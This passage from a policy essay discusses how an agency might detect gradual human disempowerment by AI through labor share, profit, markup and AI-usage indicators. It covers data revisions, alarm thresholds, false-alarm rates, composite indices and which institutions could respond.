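The labor share could also make the opposite error and give a warning that is false, or at least premature. Suppose a country's output doubles from $100 to $200 while wages stay at $60, so the labor share drops from 60% to 30%. But citizens own half of every company through a public fund, in which each of them has an equal share and one vote. The fund receives $70 of the $140 that doesn't go to wages, which brings citizens' total income to $130. The fund managers they elect also cast half the votes at every company.

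Universal basic capital would create something like this. Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell their shares, because ownership would otherwise soon become concentrated again.

Suppose instead that the government leaves the companies in private hands, taxes half of their income and pays every citizen an equal amount. Citizens still receive $130 and the labor share is still 30%, but the private owners keep all the votes and have a reason to lobby for lower payments. Neither the labor share nor household income distinguishes the two countries. An agency would have to look at who votes the shares and how easily a government could cancel the payments.

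The United States is currently very unlike the first country. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient for ownership of public stock exceeds 0.9, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. Broad ownership is therefore a weak reason to dismiss a falling labor share today, but it could become a good one if the law changed.

### Whether people would resist

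All of these cases assume that people might not resist losing their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* disputes this, arguing that gradual scenarios include the feedback that worsens disempowerment but omit the feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protest movements and new political parties. People also respond to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and a society might turn against AI long before the technology does what people fear.

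If that is right, the first signs could be political, and the labor share might never fall very far. Publishing an indicator could provoke a response that keeps the indicator from getting worse. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, makes the related point that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to fail. Their best argument is that the channels people would use to defend themselves can also be used against them. Companies lobby the governments that regulate them, and the tobacco industry spent decades shaping both policy and public opinion. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend for their income on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

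The tobacco example supports both sides. The industry delayed regulation for decades, but governments did eventually restrict smoking, and smoking rates fell in many countries. The public could still win after that delay because its votes and economic importance had not weakened. With AI, people could lose some of the leverage they need during a similar delay. Kulveit and colleagues show how resistance could fail, and their critics show that people usually resist, but neither side establishes whether people would resist in time. The outcome depends largely on whether opposition grows faster than employers' and governments' need for people declines. An agency could look for evidence in strikes by recording how much output each one stops and whether employers use AI to keep operating.

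## Setting thresholds and allowing for delays and false alarms

A warning helps only if it reaches people while they can still defend their influence. Most economic figures come out weeks or years after the events they describe, and statisticians then revise them. Economists can take much longer to agree on what a figure means. A warning procedure has to allow for both delays, and for the likelihood that most of its alarms will be false.

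### How late the figures arrive

| Indicator | How often | Delay before the first figure | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | Quarterly | About five weeks | Pay growth changes by 2.3 points on average |
| Corporate profits | Quarterly | Two months, or three for the fourth quarter | Profit growth changes by 16.3 points on average |
| Accounts of listed companies | Quarterly | About six weeks | Companies seldom restate them |
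| Economic Census | Every five years | Two years or more | Industry categories change between censuses |
| Academic markup estimates | Irregularly | One year to several years | Can change completely with the sample or method |

The averages in the first two rows come from *The Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income* (Fixler, de Francisco and Kanal, 2021), which compares BEA's early estimates for 1996 to 2018 with its latest ones. They measure growth in a single quarter at an annual rate, and count revisions in either direction. A 2.3-point revision to pay growth changes the quarter's pay by about 0.6%, and the labor share by about 0.3 percentage points. A 16.3-point revision to profit growth changes profits by about 4%, or $200 billion at the 2026 level. BEA reported that profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so an average revision could erase or double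 that increase.

Early profit figures are unreliable because the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has current data only for public corporations. Comprehensive tax data, which include private companies, arrive two years later (BEA, 2012). BEA might therefore have to estimate an unlisted AI developer's profits for two years.

BEA brings in such data once a year, as it did in September 2026. About every five years, it makes a larger revision that can also change definitions.

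The errors can also understate the danger. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, describes a period after 2021 when the national income figures overstated wages and greatly understated dividends. Anyone who relied on those figures would have overestimated workers' share of income.

Figures can also be published late or not at all. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* reports that the release for that quarter was two months late because of a 43-day government shutdown. A government could also deliberately withhold a figure it disliked, such as the labor share, though that was not the purpose of this delay.

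### The record low of 2025 and its revisions

The table shows the official labor share in seven releases in 2026. The January figure comes from Rogelberg, the May figure from Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, and the others from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Each figure was the lowest since 1947 in the data available at the time.

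| Release | Quarter | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| January | Third quarter of 2025 | 53.8% |
| May | First quarter of 2026 | 54.1% |
| June | First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| August | Second quarter of 2026 | 52.9% |
| September | Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| November | Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |
| December | Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The record low announced in May was higher than the one announced in January. The Bureau told Talking Points Memo that it had revised the January figure, which must have risen to at least 54.1%. By November, the figure for the same quarter was back at about 53.9%.

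Suppose an agency had promised to sound an alarm when the labor share fell below 54%. It would have sounded the alarm in January, withdrawn it in May and sounded it again in June.

The pay data caused most of the trouble. In January, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of hourly pay growth in the second quarter of 2025 from 4.3% to 1.1%, and in June it cut the fourth-quarter estimate from 6.3% to 3.7%. The June cut alone lowers the labor share by about a third of a percentage point, which is most of the drop from 54.1% to 53.7%. The timing fits the usual schedule of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which updates its early pay estimates about five months after a quarter ends, using the much fuller count in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages.

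Fixler and colleagues explain how to calculate a range for an early estimate. If revisions follow a normal distribution, 90% of them fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average revision. Revisions to pay growth have a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points at an annual rate, so the range is about 5.1 points either way. That is roughly 0.7 percentage points of the labor share, even if the estimate of output doesn't change. A quarterly fall smaller than this could easily disappear when the data are revised.

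Falls over several years are more reliable because upward and downward revisions to pay growth have nearly canceled out. An agency should still publish the range alongside the figure. The economist Simon Kuznets warned in 1948 that publishing single numbers encourages readers to treat estimates as firm results.

A record low is also a poor trigger on its own. When a series has been falling slowly for years, many new readings will be record lows, and later ones add little information to the first.

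### Delays in data and delays in agreement

The labor share was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, according to Crosby, and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. An alarm set to sound after a 3-point fall would have sounded before 2010, and around 2004 if the decline was steady. These dates are rough because the figures come from different revisions of the data.

The main academic papers on the decline in labor's share of income appeared around 2013, including Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin's study of the United States and Karabarbounis and Neiman's study of the worldwide decline. Economists still disagree about the cause. The data were available within months, but the decline took about thirteen years to become a major research topic.

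The rise in markups took longer to establish. De Loecker and Eeckhout first reported in 2017 that the average American markup had been rising since 1980, and in 2026 economists were still arguing about which companies belonged in the sample. Company accounts had been available every year, and the production approach to estimating markups dates from the 1980s, so someone could have made a similar estimate decades earlier.

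| | Labor share | Markups |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the change | About 2000 | About 1980 |
| Delay in the data | Months | Up to a year |
| Main papers | About 2013 | 2017 |
| State of agreement in 2026 | Most accept a fall since 2000, but not its cause | Economists dispute the size of the rise |

This test makes the indicators look more reliable than they are, because it covers only changes that economists later considered important. A fair test would also count false alarms. For example, an alarm set to sound at each new high in corporate concentration would have sounded repeatedly for about a century. In 2004, an observer would also have had good reason to expect the labor share to recover, since before 2000 it usually rose again when unemployment was low.

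The same kind of disagreement followed the 2026 releases. Raymond Robertson, a labor economist, told Rogelberg that automation was shifting income toward capital and recommended retraining. Joseph McCartin, a labor historian, told Talking Points Memo that workers lacked power. William Beach, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, pointed to the removal of immigrants, reasoning that slower growth in the workforce slows growth in total pay.

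McCartin replied that workers who have left the country aren't producing anything either, which seems right. A smaller workforce lowers the labor share only if pay slows by more than output, and Beach didn't explain why that would happen. But the three explanations call for different remedies, and publishing the figure a month earlier wouldn't have settled which was correct. Agreeing beforehand on which combination of readings would point to which cause would help more.

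### Reading the indicators together

The table gives one such set of rules. The first three columns are shares of value added, and the fourth compares markup estimates based on labor with estimates based on materials.

| Labor share | Capital cost | Pure profit | Markup estimates | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Flat | Only the labor-based one rises | Automation |
| Falls | Flat | Rises | Both rise | More power over prices |
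| Falls | Flat | Rises | Only the labor-based one rises | More power over wages |
| Falls | Falls slightly | Falls slightly | Little change | Higher taxes on production |

Combining the columns distinguishes automation, which raises capital cost, from power over wages, which raises profit. Markup estimates alone can't make this distinction.

This works only if the estimate of capital cost is right, which is doubtful during an AI boom. Suppose an economy has value added of $100, labor income of $60, and $250 of capital that costs 10% of its value per year. Capital cost is then $25, and the remaining $15 is pure profit. Firms then buy $25 of AI chips, and labor income drops to $50 while value added stays the same. How much of the $10 lost by labor counts as capital cost, and how much as pure profit, depends on the economist's estimate of the annual cost of using the chips.

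| Assumed yearly cost of the chips | Capital cost | Pure profit | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of their value | $27.50 | $22.50 | Mostly market power |
| 43% of their value | $35.75 | $14.25 | Automation |

The higher rate is the one calculated earlier for AI chips. An agency that kept using the old average rate would wrongly attribute the effects of machines to monopolies.

Two causes can also occur together. If a dominant AI supplier sells to firms that are replacing their staff, capital cost, profit and markups may all rise. Breaking up the supplier might then lower prices without bringing back any jobs.

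Indicators can also agree because they share an error. When the national accounts overstated wages and understated dividends, both errors made the situation look less worrying than it was. The table has no row for people who keep their jobs but stop making the decisions, because that could happen without changing any of the four figures.

A single reading can fit several explanations, as the latest data show. In December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that labor costs per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations had fallen by 0.8% over the year, while profits per unit had risen by 18.7%. This could reflect growing power over prices, but it could also reflect automation, since productivity at the same companies rose by 5.0%. The figures are also for accounting profits, which include the return on capital, and tariff refunds may have inflated profits during 2026. Estimates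 of capital costs and markups could separate these explanations, but they usually take years.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly accurate indicator gives mostly false alarms if the danger it detects is rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a dangerous loss of influence is under way, and an indicator detects 80% of such cases but gives a false alarm in 10% of other years. About 86% of its alarms would then be false.

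In 1,000 such years, the danger is real in 20, and the indicator detects it in 16 of them. It also gives a false alarm in 98 of the other 980 years. Only 16 of the 114 alarms are right, or 14%. In general:

chance an alarm is right = (prior × detection rate) / (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

The prior, here 2%, is the chance of danger before anyone looks at the indicator. The table shows what happens if the agency uses a stricter threshold or requires two indicators to agree.

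| Rule | Real cases detected, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Chance an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Stricter threshold: detects 50%, with 2% false alarms | 10 | 20 | 34% |
| Two indicators with unrelated errors | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| Two indicators that share half their false alarms | 13 | 49 | 21% |

A second indicator helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, and much less if they overlap. The labor share and the average markup are closer to the overlapping case, because the growth of a few very productive firms can move both. It would be better to pair the labor share with an indicator from a different source, such as the share of sampled business decisions that people still make.

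More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If an agency checks every quarter, and each check independently has a 10% chance of a false alarm, about a third of all years will include at least one. After several false alarms, people may ignore a real warning.

A 14% chance of being right can still justify a response. Ignoring risk aversion, a response is worthwhile if:

chance the alarm is right > cost of the response / harm it would prevent

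If responding to a correct alarm would prevent $1 billion of harm, a $50 million inquiry is worth starting when the alarm has more than a 5% chance of being correct. A $300 million program would need more than a 30% chance. The agency could therefore start an inquiry after one alarm and wait for a second, unrelated indicator before recommending anything expensive.

The absence of an alarm is informative as well. With the original figures, it reduces the chance of danger from 2% to about 0.5%.

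These rates are hypothetical. An agency could estimate the false-alarm rate by counting how often the labor share fell by a given amount in the past without people losing influence. It has no comparable way to estimate the detection rate, because there are no past cases of disempowerment by AI.

### What a delay costs

A late warning does more harm if the decline is speeding up, for example if the labor share falls by 0.5 percentage points in the first year and the yearly loss then doubles.

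| Year | Loss during the year | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 15.5 |

The fall in the labor share crosses a 3-point threshold in year three. If it takes two more years to confirm the figures, agree on the cause and respond, the total fall reaches 15.5 points, taking a labor share that started at 53% down to 37.5%. If the share had instead kept falling by 0.5 points a year, the total fall would have reached the threshold in year six and grown by only 1 point during a two-year delay.

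In the accelerating case, acting a year earlier roughly halves the total loss, to 7.5 points. The agency could do this by responding within one year instead of two, or by lowering the threshold to 1 point, which the decline would cross in year two.

A 1-point threshold would already have triggered a warning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' November tables, combined with the December figure, imply that the labor share fell by about 0.6 points in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and by about 1.2 points in the following year. These declines are uncomfortably close to the first two rows of the table.

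But two years are not enough to establish a pattern. The difference between the two falls is smaller than the likely range of revisions, and part of the second fall came from a burst of inflation. If the loss doubled again, the share would be a little above 50% in the third quarter of 2027. A share near 53% would be strong evidence against the accelerating path.

An agency can also work backward from the largest loss it is willing to accept. If that loss is about 8 points and a response takes two years, the alarm has to go off at 1.5 points. The agency would then have to accept many false alarms or respond faster. In some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the labor share barely moves before it collapses, so even this threshold would be too late.

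### Fixing thresholds in advance

An agency that chooses its threshold after seeing the data can always justify waiting or panicking. The argument over the 2026 record low depended largely on whether people compared it with the 1940s or with 2000. With a written rule, the agency would settle the starting date before anyone knew which date gave the more alarming result.

The rule should specify the exact series, the period of comparison, how many quarters to average, and what the agency will do when the figure crosses the threshold. Averaging four quarters reduces false alarms from revisions, but it also delays a real alarm by some months. Two stages would limit this problem:

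- A provisional alarm, using the first estimates, would start an inquiry.
- A confirmed alarm would require the fall to survive the next annual update, and would lead to a recommendation.

The threshold should apply to changes within one version of the data. When US statisticians began counting research and artistic works as investment in 2013, the measured labor share fell, even though the new definition didn't reduce anyone's pay. If the definition changes again, the agency should recalculate past readings under the new one and keep publishing the figure under the old one for a few years.

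Merger policy already uses thresholds like this. US antitrust agencies publish their HHI threshold, so companies know before they merge that they can expect closer scrutiny above it. The agencies have lowered it since 2010, which shows that a published threshold can change if people learn more. Crossing the threshold starts an investigation but doesn't decide its result, which also seems right for an indicator that is wrong more often than not.

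### Combining the indicators into one index

A single index would be easier to explain than a table of readings. Kim and colleagues argue that the Human Development Index helped broaden economic policy beyond growth and income, and they hope their AI Power Disparity Index could do the same for debates about AI. They also warn that a badly built index can mislead policymakers or hide failures.

A 2008 handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends ten steps for building an index. Four of these are especially hard for a warning system.

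The Economic Census comes out every five years, so in most quarters the index would contain guesses about concentration. A sudden change might mean only that a census figure had replaced a guess.

Suppose the index scores every indicator on a common danger scale, and the labor share gets 0 at its highest recorded level, 66.2%, and 100 at its lowest, 52.7%. If the share then falls to 50%, the agency must either leave the score at 100 or stretch the scale. Making 50% the new 100 would lower the score for 52.7% from 100 to 83, so past readings would look safer because of the new low.

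**Weights.** In the table, concentration falls while AI takes over more decisions. Each indicator has a danger score from 0 to 100.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 40 | 40 |
| Concentration | 60 | 30 |
| Decisions made by AI | 20 | 50 |
| Index with equal weights | 40 | 40 |
| Index with 60% on concentration, 20% on each of the others | 48 | 36 |
| Index with 60% on AI decisions, 20% on each of the others | 32 | 44 |

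The same data can show no change, an improvement or a deterioration with different weights. No calculation can determine the right weights, because they depend on whether people worry more about power passing to a few companies or to AI systems.

The agency should recalculate the index with many plausible sets of weights and publish the results. If the index rises under nearly all of them, the weights don't matter much. If it rises under only half, the index adds little to the separate indicators.

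An index is therefore better for getting attention than for triggering a response. An average can also hide one extreme reading among several ordinary ones, so each indicator should keep its own threshold.

### Faster data

Payroll records could provide an earlier signal than the national accounts. Employers typically pay their staff at least once a month, and the companies that process these payments can see changes in pay by occupation almost immediately. If pay for customer service staff fell while their employers' sales held up, automation would be one likely explanation.

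However, payroll companies have data only on their own clients, and their data omit the self-employed. A labor share also can't be calculated from pay alone. Early pay figures can be badly wrong, as the revision from 4.3% to 1.1% shows. Speeding up the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages might be more useful, since a reliable figure after two months instead of five would have prevented some of the confusion in 2026.

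AI developers have even faster data, because they can see within a day which tasks customers give their systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published its estimate of how much of its own research Claude had led in August. But developers publish such figures voluntarily, and could stop if the figures became embarrassing. To rely on them, an agency would need a legal right to receive them.

Fast and slow data are most useful together. Payroll and usage records could trigger a provisional alarm, and revised national accounts could confirm or cancel it.

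### When companies manage the figure

If a figure has consequences, the people it measures will try to change it. American business owners relabeled salaries as profit after 1986 to save on taxes, and they could do the reverse if a low labor share cost them money.

Suppose the government imposes an extra tax on companies whose labor share is below 40%. A software company has value added of $100 million and pays $30 million in wages, so its labor share is 30%. It buys a cleaning company with value added of $40 million and wages of $34 million. The combined company pays $64 million in wages out of $140 million in value added, or 46%, so it avoids the tax even though everyone still does the same work as before.

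The national labor share is harder to manipulate, because this purchase wouldn't change it. A trigger for national policy should therefore use national totals wherever possible. Measures of AI use are much easier to manipulate, because a handful of developers hold the records and decide how to classify them. A developer could make automation appear to fall by counting a task as collaborative whenever a user clicked a button to approve it. Outside auditors would need to classify a random sample of the original records themselves.

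Governments also have reasons to influence the figures, so it would help to have the alarm published by a body that neither benefits from reassuring figures nor controls the response.

### Who would have to act

The statistical agencies that publish most of these figures have no power to act on them. If the cause is market power, antitrust agencies can challenge mergers and sue dominant companies, although a major case can take years. If employers have gained power over wages, lawmakers can restrict non-compete agreements or strengthen unions. If the cause is automation, the main remedies are taxes, public payments and broader ownership, which in the United States mostly require Congress. When several causes are plausible, each of these bodies can reasonably wait for another to act.

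Congress could shorten the delay by passing a law that takes effect only when an indicator crosses a threshold. US unemployment insurance already works somewhat like this. Workers can receive extra weeks of benefits when unemployment in their state passes certain levels, without Congress having to hold a new vote during each recession.

The case for deciding early is stronger for disempowerment than for recessions, because voters and workers have more leverage to win such a law now than they would after a large fall in the need for their labor. But Congress could repeal the law, and the companies that stood to pay would have the greatest incentive to lobby for repeal just as the indicator approached the threshold.

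An automatic response also has to be tolerable when the alarm is false. Permanent restrictions on AI would be very costly if six alarms out of seven were mistaken. Temporarily increasing payments to households would be easier to reverse, as would having the government buy shares in the largest companies at market prices and hold them for all citizens. After a false alarm, the government could sell the shares, though at a loss if their price had fallen.
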